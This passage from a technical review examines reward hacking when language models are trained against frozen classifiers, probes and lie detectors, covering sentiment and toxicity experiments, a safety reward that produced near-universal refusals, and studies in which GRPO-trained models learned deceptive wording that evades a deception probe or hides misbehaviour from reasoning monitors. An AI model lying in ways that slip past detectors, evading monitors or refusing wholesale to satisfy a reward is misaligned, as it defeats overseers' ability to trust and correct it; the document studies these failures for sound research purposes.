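The proxy score doesn't show whether quality has passed its peak, so the trainer needs a second measurement. The most direct is to ask people to rate the texts, but this is slow and expensive. Distinguishing a generator that wins 52 percent of comparisons from one that wins 50 percent takes about 2,400 comparisons, which few trainers could repeat every hundred steps. People also have biases. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that users tend to prefer long answers and that reward models pick up this preference. If the generator has learned to pad its texts, raters may make the same mistake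 as the classifier. Gao and colleagues recall an earlier experiment in which a robot hand, trained on human feedback, learned to look as though it was grasping a ball.

An average rating can also hide a specific fault. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots trained on visual rewards, found cases in which overall task success rose while one kind of failure became more common. Checking only whether the average fell would have missed this. Raters of text would likewise have to look for specific faults, such as invented citations, and would need some idea beforehand of what those might be.

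A held-out classifier takes very little compute to run and can score every batch. It exposes quirks of the training classifier but not errors that the two share, and they will share many if they have the same architecture or learned from the same labels. Trainers often compare only the two average scores. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that this misses disagreements among the highest-scoring texts, which influence training most, and instead compares the full distributions of scores every 300 steps. A held-out classifier also becomes less independent with use, because a trainer who tries fifty settings and keeps the one it scores highest has started to optimise against it.

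Another check is to collect new labels on the generator's latest texts and train a fresh classifier on them. This addresses the main weakness of a held-out classifier trained on old data, which, like the original classifier, is unfamiliar with new kinds of text. If the fresh classifier ranks the new texts differently from the original, the original's scores for them are no longer reliable. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a similar test with a gold model. Every 50 steps, it measures how often the proxy and gold models agree on which of two newly generated texts is better. Agreement near 50 percent means that the proxy no longer provides useful guidance, even if its scores are still rising. The fresh classifier inherits any mistakes in the new labels and soon becomes outdated because the generator keeps changing. Trainers can also use it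 as the new reward, but each further round of retraining gains less, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

The trainer can measure diversity without labels, by counting the distinct answers to each prompt or calculating the share of word pairs in a batch that are distinct. A sudden fall in diversity often means that the generator is repeating a phrase or template that the classifier overrates, as in Branwen's runs. But some loss of diversity is normal even with a perfect scorer. High diversity doesn't guarantee quality either, since random tokens would score higher on most diversity measures than any human writer, and a legal model can cite a different irrelevant case in every answer.

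## Fixed classifiers for sentiment, toxicity and style

Sentiment, toxicity and style are convenient properties for testing what happens when a generator trains against a frozen classifier, because readers can usually tell fairly quickly, without looking anything up, whether a text is cheerful, rude or vivid. The early experiments used human judges, while more recent ones mostly rely on held-out classifiers.

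### A sentiment classifier with a known score

Ziegler and colleagues began with a task whose reward they knew exactly. They trained a small classifier on Amazon product reviews, half positive and half negative, then trained GPT-2 to continue passages from novels, using the classifier's log-odds that a continuation was positive as the reward.

Because they knew the reward, they could measure how much is lost by training only on people's choices. A simulated labeller always picked the continuation with the highest classifier score, and they trained a reward model on those picks. With 20,000 to 60,000 picks, training the generator on the reward model raised the classifier's score nearly as much as training it on the classifier directly. In Gao and colleagues' later terms, the classifier was the gold model and the reward model was the proxy. These runs had a KL target of 8 nats, and at that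 distance from the original model, the proxy's errors had little effect.

They also plotted the classifier's score against KL. The score kept rising as the generator moved further from the original GPT-2. A peak was unlikely, since the plotted score was also the training reward. But the texts became less natural, as the paper's samples from runs with and without a KL penalty show.

With the penalty, the continuations were fluent. Some suited the story, such as one in which a police officer looks up "with a friendly smile". Others sounded like customer reviews, probably because the classifier had learned about positive sentiment from product reviews. After a passage in which a character rises to her feet "as calmly as possible" to face another, GPT-2 continued, "I love this. I love this whole room."

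Without the KL penalty, GPT-2 continued all the printed passages with the same string, "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The average score was about 8, meaning the classifier gave these texts a 99.97 percent probability of being positive. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus made the gibberish more varied but left the score about the same.

The labellers preferred the generator trained on human choices 77 percent of the time, which suggests that a classifier for product reviews is a poor guide to what people find "positive and happy" in fiction. This doesn't show that training on the Amazon classifier made the generator worse, because Ziegler and colleagues did not report a comparison between the classifier-trained generator and the untrained one.

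Frozen reward models did well when they were trained on people's choices on the task itself. With 5,000 such choices for training, labellers preferred the tuned generator to the untuned one for 88 percent of passages when the goal was happy text, and for 86 percent when it was vivid description. However, the same labelling company supplied both the training choices and the final judgements, so the generator may have learned some of the labellers' quirks.

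A software bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so GPT-2 was trained towards low scores while its text stayed close to natural language. Because the instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, GPT-2 soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The KL penalty had kept the text fluent, but it had not stopped the reward from determining the content.

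### Folk tunes and a weak reward model

For *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, Branwen used Ziegler and colleagues' code with a less reliable scorer. He wanted GPT-2 to write better folk tunes in ABC notation, which represents notes as letters. Between November 2019 and January 2020 he completed about 23 rounds of training. In each round he trained the reward model on the ratings so far, froze it, trained GPT-2 against it with PPO, and rated pairs of new tunes after listening to about ten seconds of each. He recorded 7,429 ratings, but that count is too high because he entered each tie as two ratings.

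Early PPO runs collapsed within about 3,000 steps, and later ones lasted up to 9,000. A collapsed generator typically repeated one note or a short figure until it reached the length limit. Branwen had expected a reward model to detect repetition easily. When his didn't, he compiled a list of more than a hundred fragments typical of the repetitive tunes, and his software marked any tune containing one as the loser. It did the same for tunes too broken to play.

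The automatic judgments brought the reward model's training data to 25,508 examples, about 71 percent of which came from rules rather than listening. The collapses continued, and Branwen later suspected that the rules had trained the reward model to detect faulty notation instead of bad music.

With a stronger KL penalty, training still collapsed, but suddenly after a long stable period rather than gradually. The reward model's errors on unfamiliar tunes are a likely cause, but the small batches may also have contributed. Branwen's two graphics cards could handle only 18 tunes per update, compared with 512 texts in the original settings, which made each update much noisier.

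For the final test, Branwen stopped a run at about 7,000 steps, before he expected it to collapse, and compared its tunes with the untuned generator's without knowing which was which. The tuned generator won 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44 percent. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38 to 51 percent, so the tuning may have made no difference or made the tunes slightly worse. A large improvement is very unlikely, at least to Branwen's ear, even though the reward model was trained on his preferences, which should have favoured the tuned generator.

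Branwen had too few ratings, and he thought each one also gave the reward model too little information. OpenAI's labellers compared several continuations of the same passage, so their choices depended on relatively small differences. Branwen's pairs were unrelated tunes that differed in almost every respect, so the reward model had to learn which differences mattered.

A hard-coded rule caused a separate failure. To get complete sentences, the original code gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the expected place. ABC notation rarely uses full stops, so nearly every tune earned −1 regardless of its score from the reward model, which left GPT-2 with almost nothing to learn from. If a tune did contain a full stop, training would probably have favoured it for that reason alone. The rule had caused no noticeable trouble in Branwen's earlier work on poems, and he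 found and removed it only after wondering how the scores for music could be so wrong.

### When most toxicity alarms are false

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried to make a language model less toxic by filtering its training data, filtering its outputs and steering decoding, then compared a toxicity classifier's scores with human judgements. They did not use reinforcement learning, but their results are useful here because all three methods favour texts with low toxicity scores, as a reward would.

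The training-data filter removed web documents with high toxicity scores, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model was trained on the rest. The strictest filter kept 22 percent of the documents. For output filtering, the model generated up to four continuations, and the software returned the first one that a BERT classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none passed. PPLM, the steered-decoding method, uses a small classifier to adjust the model's internal activations during generation.

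Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw, scored the results. It had also scored the documents for the training filter, but output filtering did not use it, so it was a held-out classifier for that method. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

| Method | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
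| None | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filter | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Steered decoding | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| All three | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations for every setting. On average, their toxicity ratings fell along with the classifier's, as human ratings mostly did in Peng and colleagues' experiments with a classifier in the loss. The raters also found the filtered texts about as comprehensible and grammatical as the unfiltered ones.

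The agreement was much worse among the texts that still scored as toxic. After strong intervention, people judged most continuations with a score above 0.75 to be harmless. This can happen without the classifier getting worse. Suppose it gives high scores to 100 toxic texts and 20 harmless ones out of 1,000, so 83 percent of its high scores are correct. If an intervention removes 95 of those toxic texts and none of the harmless ones, only 5 of the remaining 25 high scores are correct. Any further reduction in the score then comes mostly from avoiding harmless texts.

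Many of those harmless texts mentioned particular groups of people. With the strictest training filter, 30.2 percent of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Rewarding a generator for low scores could therefore train it to avoid the subject. Welbl and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether lower automatic scores would further reduce the toxicity that people notice.

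Welbl and colleagues found that filtering the training data harmed the model's ability to predict text about some groups and in some dialects more than others. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering harmed its predictions more for sentences about women. It also harmed predictions more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in White-aligned English, although the model was already much worse at predicting African-American English.

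The classifier itself, Perspective, had a dialect bias. When the unfiltered model continued tweets in African-American English, Perspective flagged at least one of 25 continuations as toxic for 72 percent of tweets, compared with 59 percent of tweets in White-aligned English. Human raters found almost no difference, with average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10. They rated only 100 samples for each combination of model and dialect, so they could have missed a small difference.

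Average prediction loss can also barely change when a filter severely reduces coverage. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts at least a fraction ε of texts, it can raise the loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/*n* on a text of *n* tokens. With an acceptance rate of one quarter and texts of 100 tokens, the limit is 0.014 nats, tiny compared with the model's loss of about 2.4. A filter that rejected every text about women could stay within this limit. A trainer would have to look at what the filtered model writes about women to notice the problem.

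### Safety rewards and refusals

More recent work often trains chat assistants on safety classifiers, which judge whether a reply would help someone do harm. An assistant can easily satisfy such a classifier by refusing. Alibaba's Qwen team tested this in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of safety classifiers and uses one to train the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B.

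The simpler of two rewards was 1 if the classifier judged both the model's reasoning and its reply safe, and 0 otherwise. The hybrid reward combined the classifier with a helpfulness score *s* from another reward model:

- unsafe reply: the lower of *s* and −10
- refusal: the lower of *s* and −5
- any other reply: *s*.

The hybrid reward favours a safe reply that offers some help over a refusal, as long as the reply's helpfulness score is above −5. The training prompts were all harmful requests, so with the simple reward a refusal was always a good answer, and no training example penalised refusing too often.

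To avoid measuring success with the training classifier, the team judged safety with two other models: the much larger Qwen3-235B and WildGuard, an independent safety classifier that also counted refusals. The figures are percentages, and the last column shows wins on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness.

| Training | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
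| Without reasoning: none | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
| Simple reward | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 |
| Hybrid reward | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| With reasoning: none | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 |
| Simple reward | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 |
| Hybrid reward | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 |

The simple reward produced a generator that refused almost everything in the test. Both held-out judges rated its replies safe, probably correctly. The generator had found a correct but useless way to satisfy the classifier, without exploiting its errors. A held-out safety classifier can't detect this problem because it measures the same incomplete goal, so the team needed a separate measure of refusals.

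The test set contained 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, but the report doesn't specify which of them the refusal rate covers. If it covers all the prompts, the generator trained without reasoning must have refused at least 135 of the harmless ones, even if it refused every harmful one. If it covers only the harmful prompts, the high rate is less worrying. The small drop on Arena-Hard suggests that the generator still answered most ordinary requests.

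The hybrid reward nearly eliminated the refusals but gave up some of the safety gain. When the generator replied without reasoning, WildGuard classified 1.9 percent of its replies as unsafe, while Qwen3-235B classified 13.5 percent as unsafe. Both figures are much lower than the untrained model's, so the improvement is probably real, but a trainer who relied only on WildGuard would think the problem was nearly solved. The generator's accuracy with reasoning on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, also fell from 55.9 to 51.2 percent.

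Other recent projects combine a safety score with a second signal that discourages refusals. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses a moderation classifier's score for harmful prompts and a general reward model for harmless ones. It reports a better balance between safety and refusals than with a single reward model for all prompts. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trains a model that reads both images and text. Its reward is a language model's safety score minus a penalty for refusing harmless requests. When the score and the penalty had about equal weight, the model oscillated between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests, so the final version gave safety much more weight.

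### Checking toxicity rewards with other models

Rewriting toxic comments raises a similar problem, because a generator can remove all the toxicity by replacing the comment with an unrelated polite sentence. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, prevented this with a reward that adds a BERT classifier's probability that the new text is non-toxic to a score for how close its meaning is to the original. They first trained a language model on a small set of human rewrites, then trained it on this reward with GRPO.

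They measured the results with a different toxicity classifier, a different similarity model and a third model that judged grammar, and report that their method outperformed earlier ones. The combined measure multiplies the three scores, so a rewrite that fails on toxicity or grammar gets zero. This measure is an imperfect stand-in for quality. Human rewrites averaged 65.4 on it, while ParaDetox, an older and much smaller model, averaged 67.8. The human rewrites may have been mediocre, since Yu and colleagues complain of uneven quality in such data, but a score above the human average still doesn't establish that a generator writes better than people.

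A held-out classifier should be suited to the text it scores, as well as independent of the reward classifier. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) uses one hate-speech classifier as the reward for PPO and another to score replies to 500 held-out prompts at every step. Plotting both scores throughout training is good practice because it can show when they diverge. However, the second classifier is called da-electra-hatespeech-detection, and "da" is the standard code for Danish. If its developers built it for Danish, its scores for English text are hard to interpret. The set-up largely follows a public Hugging Face example, so other experiments may have the same weakness.

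Classifiers of the same property can also score the same change in a generator differently. Tuning against one detector of machine-written text may bring larger gains on that detector than on another, although *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports gains that carried over to other detectors.

A toxicity score doesn't measure fluency, so some trainers measure fluency separately. *RL-IF* (2026), a paper on tracing how training data influence reinforcement learning, compared its method with an ordinary training run at the same level of toxicity. Matching toxicity prevents a generator from appearing more fluent merely because training changed it less. The new method's texts had a median perplexity of 43.4 under GPT-2 Large, which had no role in the reward, compared with 50.5 for the ordinary run. In both cases, fewer than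 half a percent of four-token sequences were repeats within a text, so neither generator had collapsed into the kind of repetition that Branwen heard. The comparison omits the untrained generator, so it doesn't show whether toxicity training made the text less fluent.

Held-out models now do much of the checking that people did in the experiments of 2019 to 2021. The main safety tests in the Qwen report and all four measures that Yu and colleagues used relied on models. Such checks can easily catch gibberish, repetition and blanket refusals. They are less reliable for the false alarms that Welbl and colleagues found, because toxicity classifiers often share a bias against texts by or about marginalised groups. Scores from two classifiers could both improve greatly partly because the generator has stopped mentioning gay people. To find out, someone would have to read what the generator writes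 when a prompt raises the subject.

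## Lie detectors and hallucination probes as the source of reward

The truth of an answer is harder to check than its tone, and may take a reader an hour of research. A classifier that sees only the text also has difficulty, because a fluent false answer looks much like a true one. Some researchers therefore use probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property of the text, such as whether it contains a lie, from the language model's internal activations. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for every token as it processes the text.

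The simplest probe is a logistic regression, *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*). Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer and one token, and training on labelled examples sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Once the language model has processed the text, the probe needs almost no further computation.

### A frozen copy or the generator itself

A trainer who uses a probe as a reward must choose which model's activations the probe reads. One option is to run each new text through a frozen copy of the original model. The reward then depends only on the text, as it does with a sentiment classifier, so the generator can raise the reward only by changing what it writes.

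The other option is to read the activations of the generator in training. The generator's weights then affect both the text and the reward for a given text, and the gradient of the expected reward gains a term:

∇J = E[*r* ∇log π] + E[∇*r*].

The policy gradient, E[*r* ∇log π], changes which texts the generator writes, while the extra term, E[∇*r*], changes the generator's activations on a given text. Training on the extra term may produce a generator that tells the same lies with activations that the probe scores as honest. GRPO and PPO omit this term, but the activations can still shift as a side effect of training, and the probe's scores then no longer measure what they originally did.

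*Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a paper on when reinforcement learning teaches a model to bluff, measured such a shift. In eight runs after which the model was almost never honest, a frozen probe was 51 to 73 percent accurate, while a probe refitted after training was at least 97 percent accurate. The frozen probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was still at least 0.916. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from a decision threshold that no longer suited the new activations.

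*The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that models trained against a deception probe learned to evade it in a realistic programming task. It lists two ways to do so, one of which is altering the activations. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model prevents this, but the generator can still learn to use wording that misleads the probe.

### Training with a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests whether training with a lie detector makes a generator honest or teaches it to lie undetected. Cundy and Gleave used several commercial language models to produce a dataset of about 65,000 pairs of answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, an app's log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer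 describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if it contradicts the context given to the assistant.

The detector was a logistic regression on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, at the last token of the answer. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5 percent of the pairs and kept another 5 percent for the final test. On the remaining 58,500 pairs its AUROC was 0.993. Adjusting the threshold to catch more lies also produced more false alarms. The detector caught about 68 percent of lies at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, and about 91 percent at a rate of 1 percent.

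The experiment imagines two kinds of labeller. Inexpensive labellers can't recognise the lies and tend to prefer them, so an expensive expert reviews every answer that the detector flags. Cundy and Gleave simulated both with fixed rewards: 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. Software then picked the preferred answer in each pair at random, with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula:

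- undetected lie over truth: σ(2 − 1) = 0.73
- detected lie over truth: σ(−1 − 1) = 0.12

The paper gives the probability for a detected lie as about 5 percent, which doesn't follow from its formula. A reward of −2 would give 4.7 percent, but the paper also uses −1 in its later calculations, so the 5 percent is probably a slip.

Cundy and Gleave first fine-tuned Llama on the preferred answers to produce the reference model. They then trained it further with either DPO, which learns directly from the pairs, or GRPO. For GRPO, they trained a reward model on the pairs and used it to score eight new answers to each prompt. They used GPT-4o to classify the final answers as deceptive or not, and its labels matched those of human labellers 91 percent of the time. The table shows the results for three of the trained generators, each on 100 test prompts.

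| Training | Lies caught by the detector during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception changed abruptly with the detector's catch rate. Over 85 percent of answers were deceptive when the detector caught less than about 70 to 75 percent of lies, and most were honest when it caught more. The change occurs nearer 60 percent in an appendix, so the exact threshold is uncertain. With DPO, deception increased gradually as the catch rate fell, and stayed under 25 percent at realistic catch rates. The most successful runs made Llama more honest than the original model, which gave deceptive answers to 22 percent of the prompts, often where the context described outsiders forcing the assistant to lie.

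### Why lying paid

If the detector catches a lie with probability *t*, the lie's expected reward is

−1 × *t* + 2 × (1 − *t*) = 2 − 3*t*.

The truth always receives a reward of 1, so lies that a generator chooses without regard to the detector have no advantage over the truth once the detector catches a third of them. At a catch rate of 70 percent, such a lie receives a reward of −0.1 on average. The preference labels imply a similar limit, favouring the truth overall once the detector catches more than 38 percent of lies.

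Yet GRPO produced mostly lies even when the detector caught far more than a third of the lies in the dataset. The generators' lies can't have been typical of the dataset, so GRPO must have selected the kinds that the detector tends to miss, since a missed lie earns a reward of 2. Cundy and Gleave confirmed that the detector used for labelling missed nearly all of the trained generators' lies. The generators never received the detector's scores, but the reward model had learned from its labels which kinds of lie weren't penalized.

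The detector always read the original Llama's activations, so this evasion came entirely from wording. In one test question, a visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified a museum exhibit about a company's environmental record, which the assistant's context describes as fabricated. The dataset's deceptive answer is a plain yes, and the detector gives it a lie probability above 0.9999. A GRPO-trained generator replied that the exhibit was based on public reports and needed no independent verification, and this answer got 0.0006. A more direct lie from the same generator got 0.12, which is still low compared with the thresholds in these experiments, since even a threshold of 0.999 caught about 80 percent of the dataset's lies.

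The generator trained with a 57 percent catch rate wrote answers that mostly scored below the training threshold but well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught many of the lies that escaped detection, but with more false alarms. The labels recorded only whether a lie scored above or below the threshold, so training put little pressure on the generator to lower its scores further. Lowering the threshold would work less well on the DPO generator. Its scores were also elevated, but 85 percent of its answers were truthful, so many of the new alarms would be false.

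### What kept the honest runs honest

A stronger KL penalty made the model more honest when the detector was mediocre. With a detector that caught about 68 percent of lies, Cundy and Gleave found that deception fell towards zero as they raised β, the strength of the penalty. When β was below 0.05, about 90 percent of answers were undetected lies. At β = 0.001, the answers also collapsed into a template beginning with a promise of caution and the words "Initial reports suggest". The penalty helped because it kept the model close to a reference model that seldom lied. It would equally preserve the lies of a dishonest reference model.

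At a catch rate of about 91 percent, β made much less difference, although the generator still had an incentive to lie. An undetected lie earns one point more than the truth, so at the optimum for β = 0.1, the usual setting, the odds of producing one rather than the truth would be e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times those under the reference model. The generator probably stayed honest because the reward model had not learned to recognise undetected lies. The 58,500 pairs contain about 5,000 of them at a catch rate of 91 percent, compared with about 19,000 at 68 percent.

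A second reward model, trained on the simulated rewards and not just on noisy preferences, provides further evidence. It identified about 55 percent of undetected lies at a catch rate of 70 percent, and 35 percent at a catch rate of 88 percent. A generator trained on it needed a higher catch rate, above about 75 percent, to become honest. Training on the more accurate reward model thus made the generator more prone to deceive. Cundy and Gleave doubt that recognition alone explains the result, because deception fell from about 90 percent to 25 percent as the catch rate rose from 70 to 88 percent.

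DPO had less opportunity to discover evasive wording because it never tried out new answers. With a detector that caught 82 percent of lies, a DPO generator that lied as often as lies were labeled as preferred would have lied 23 percent of the time. The actual generator lied 15 percent of the time, so it showed no sign of having learned to beat the detector. Besides exploring, GRPO also differed from DPO in using a separate reward model and a small entropy bonus.

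### When a lie detector saves labels

Random checks would avoid the selection problem, because an answer's wording can't affect whether an expert reviews it. In the experiment, they would also have taken less work. Half of the roughly 120,000 answers were lies, so a detector that caught 80 percent of lies required 54,600 expert labels, including those needed to train it. Reviewing a third of the answers at random, about 40,000, would have been enough to keep lies from increasing the reward on average.

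A detector reduces the number of expert labels needed when lies are rare. Suppose one answer in ten is a lie and the trainer accepts a less accurate detector trained on 300 lies. The whole procedure then takes 18,000 expert labels. If those labels were instead spread at random, they would cover 15 percent of answers, and a lie would have an expected reward of 2 − 3 × 0.15 = 1.55, more than a truthful answer receives. (The paper gives 1.475, but the conclusion is the same.) With the detector, a lie chosen without regard to the detector has an expected reward of −0.4. Developers have a reason to use such detectors despite the risk.

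Trusting the detector's alarms instead of sending them to an expert could save more labels. In Cundy and Gleave's early tests, this still produced mostly honest generators when the detector caught 80 to 90 percent of lies. Above 90 percent, deception rose again. To catch that many lies, the detector also flagged more truthful answers, and the reward model may have learned from those mistakes which wording triggered the detector.

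Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that they used a single dataset, models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and simulated labellers. The detector was trained on the same kind of answers that it later labelled, whereas a developer might have few examples of realistic lies. Scale could help, because the detector's AUROC rose from 0.981 for a 1-billion-parameter model to 0.995 for a 70-billion-parameter one, but it could also hurt, because a larger reward model might learn to recognise undetected lies from fewer examples. Cundy and Gleave recommend catch rates above 90 percent, off-policy training, a strong KL penalty and a separate detector that takes no part in training.

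The same problem can occur with monitors that check a model's written reasoning. As Cundy and Gleave note, OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising the misbehaviour such a monitor detects can hide it instead of removing it.

### Rewarding corrections of invented facts

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, had more success with probes as a reward. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, and they wanted Google's Gemma-3-12B to hallucinate less, meaning to present fewer false or invented claims as fact. Checking every claim with a web search during training would have been too expensive. They estimated a cost of at least $344,064 for 300 training steps, compared with $3,818 for probes. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, therefore checked a large sample of claims once, and the probes learned to imitate its judgements.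 The pipeline works as follows:

1. Gemma writes long answers to about 20,000 factual questions. Gemini extracts nearly five million claims and checks them with a web search. It finds 23 percent unsupported.
2. Gemma reconsiders each unsupported claim and maintains, corrects or retracts it. Gemini grades the results. Only 15 percent of the corrections succeed, compared with 69 percent of the retractions, which don't have to supply the right answer.
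3. Four probes learn from these labels. One locates claims, one estimates whether a claim is unsupported, and two grade corrections and retractions respectively.
4. During reinforcement learning, the generator writes new answers, and the probes select claims that they consider at least 70 percent likely to be unsupported. The generator writes 32 responses to each selected claim.
5. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes each response. The matching probe reads the copy's activations and estimates the probability that the response is a good correction or retraction. This estimate becomes the main part of the reward.

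The probes weren't trained to judge whether a response was readable or specific, so Prasad and colleagues added further rules. The original Gemma wrote an assessment of each response. Illegible, badly formatted or overlong responses received a reward of −0.2. Responses received 0 if they were too vague, mentioned the exercise itself, or didn't do what they claimed to do. The rest received the probe's estimate, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95, but corrections that failed a stricter test of specificity could receive at most 0.65.

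Retractions needed another restraint because retracting a claim is much easier than fixing it. The training software subtracted an adjustable penalty λ from the retraction probe's estimate and multiplied the result by 0.65. After each step it changed λ by 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4), so retractions became less rewarding whenever they exceeded 40 percent. At step 60 of 360, the generator correctly retracted half of the unsupported claims that the probes caught, but fixed fewer than 3 percent. By the end it fixed about 17 percent and correctly retracted 36 percent, which suggests that the penalty kept it from relying almost entirely on retractions.

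### What the 58 percent consists of

Prasad and colleagues report 58 percent fewer hallucinations for the trained generator working with the probes, which pause it at suspicious claims and insert its corrections into the answer. The table gives averages per answer over three random seeds. The net figures subtract claims that the generator successfully fixed or retracted, and add true claims that it wrongly withdrew or changed.

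| Set-up | Unsupported claims written | Net unsupported claims | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no corrections | 17.5 | 17.5 | – |
| Untrained, with corrections | 13.0 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained, no corrections | 15.8 | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained, with corrections | 9.6 | 7.4 | 58% |

Of the 58 percentage points, 10 came from the generator making fewer unsupported claims without any help. Another 35 came from it making fewer unsupported claims in the rest of an answer after a correction was inserted, and the remaining 13 came from the corrections themselves. Much of the benefit did not require training, since the untrained Gemma achieved a 31 percent reduction with the same probes and insertions. The last row also used the response that the probes rated best out of 32 for each claim, but with a single response the reduction was still about 57 percent.

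Supervised training on Gemini's graded corrections and retractions gave a 39 percent reduction with insertions, in a single run, but did not reduce the unsupported claims that the generator made without help. Prasad and colleagues also used the untrained generator to compare the probes with Gemma's own written judgements. When the probes picked the best of 256 responses, 34 percent of the caught claims ended up fixed or correctly retracted, compared with 22 percent when Gemma rated the same responses in writing. Gemma's activations evidently contain information about accuracy that it does not use in its written verdicts. In an earlier version of the project, training on those verdicts made hallucinations more frequent.

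### Checks for gaming

The trained generator made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not reduce its errors by making fewer claims. Gemini chose its answers over the original model's in 50.9 percent of comparisons, so overall quality changed little. Scores on ten standard benchmarks were also similar. The largest drop was from 69.2 to 67.2 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

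Prasad and colleagues also checked whether training had damaged the probes. Choosing among responses with the reward probes worked almost equally well whether the probes read the frozen copy or the trained generator. The detection probes, which read the generator's own activations in this test, caught 62 percent of unsupported claims before training and 61 percent afterwards. *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, an online post, objects that optimising against a tool for inspecting models eventually degrades the tool. That didn't happen here, but the result covers one task and 360 steps, and the reward never depended on evading the detection probes. Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might change the outcome.

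The most serious fault came from the reward rules, none of which rewarded Gemma for maintaining a claim. As a result, Gemma went from maintaining 37 percent of the true claims that the probes wrongly flagged to maintaining practically none after training. This resembles the blanket refusals in the Qwen team's safety experiment, where the reward also left out something the trainers wanted. The harm was limited, since the probes wrongly flagged only about one true claim per answer, and the 58 percent figure already includes the resulting errors.

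In about 3 percent of answers, an inserted correction mistakenly retracted something and derailed the rest of the text. One answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real legal case, began with a successful correction. The model later wrote that it knew of no such case, then alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and also graded the final results, so a mistake that Gemini makes consistently could raise both the reward and the measured success. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand during the project, which would probably have exposed large errors. Grading the final results with a different fact-checker would have been a stronger test.

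### Why the outcomes differed

*Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's web article about the project, attributes the result to the frozen copy. Training can change the generator's text but not how the copy turns that text into the activations the probes read. This can't be the whole explanation, because Cundy and Gleave's detector also read a frozen model, and GRPO training still produced models that evaded it. The two experiments differ in several other ways.

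| Factor | Cundy and Gleave | Prasad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations supplying the training signal | Original Llama, frozen | Original Gemma, frozen |
| Role of the probe | Labels fixed pairs, from which a reward model learns | Scores each new response directly |
| Highest reward | A lie that the detector misses | A correction that the probe rates as successful |
| Examples used to train the probe | 2,925 pairs | 489,260 corrections and 138,498 retractions |
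| Responses compared in a group | 8 | 32 |
| KL coefficient | 0.1 by default | 0.02, with a new reference model every 192 steps |
| Further restraints | Penalties for gibberish and unfinished answers | Legibility, specificity and a charge on retractions |

Exploration and a weak KL penalty contributed to deception in Cundy and Gleave's runs. Prasad and colleagues allowed at least as much exploration, and their penalty put no fixed limit on total drift because they replaced the reference model partway through. Their generator still improved, so neither factor seems enough to cause evasion by itself. However, the KL coefficients aren't directly comparable because the reward scales and algorithms differ.

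The incentives are a more likely explanation. Cundy and Gleave deliberately rewarded an undetected lie more than the truth, to represent labellers who reward answers they like, so their generator gained if it both lied and evaded the detector. Prasad and colleagues' generator would earn the same for a correction that fooled the probe as for one that was right, so it gained nothing from being wrong. Fooling the probe could still have been easier than correcting facts, but retracting a claim was also easy and usually acceptable. If Cundy and Gleave had lowered the reward for an undetected lie to 1, lying would have had no advantage over the truth, however rarely the detector caught it.

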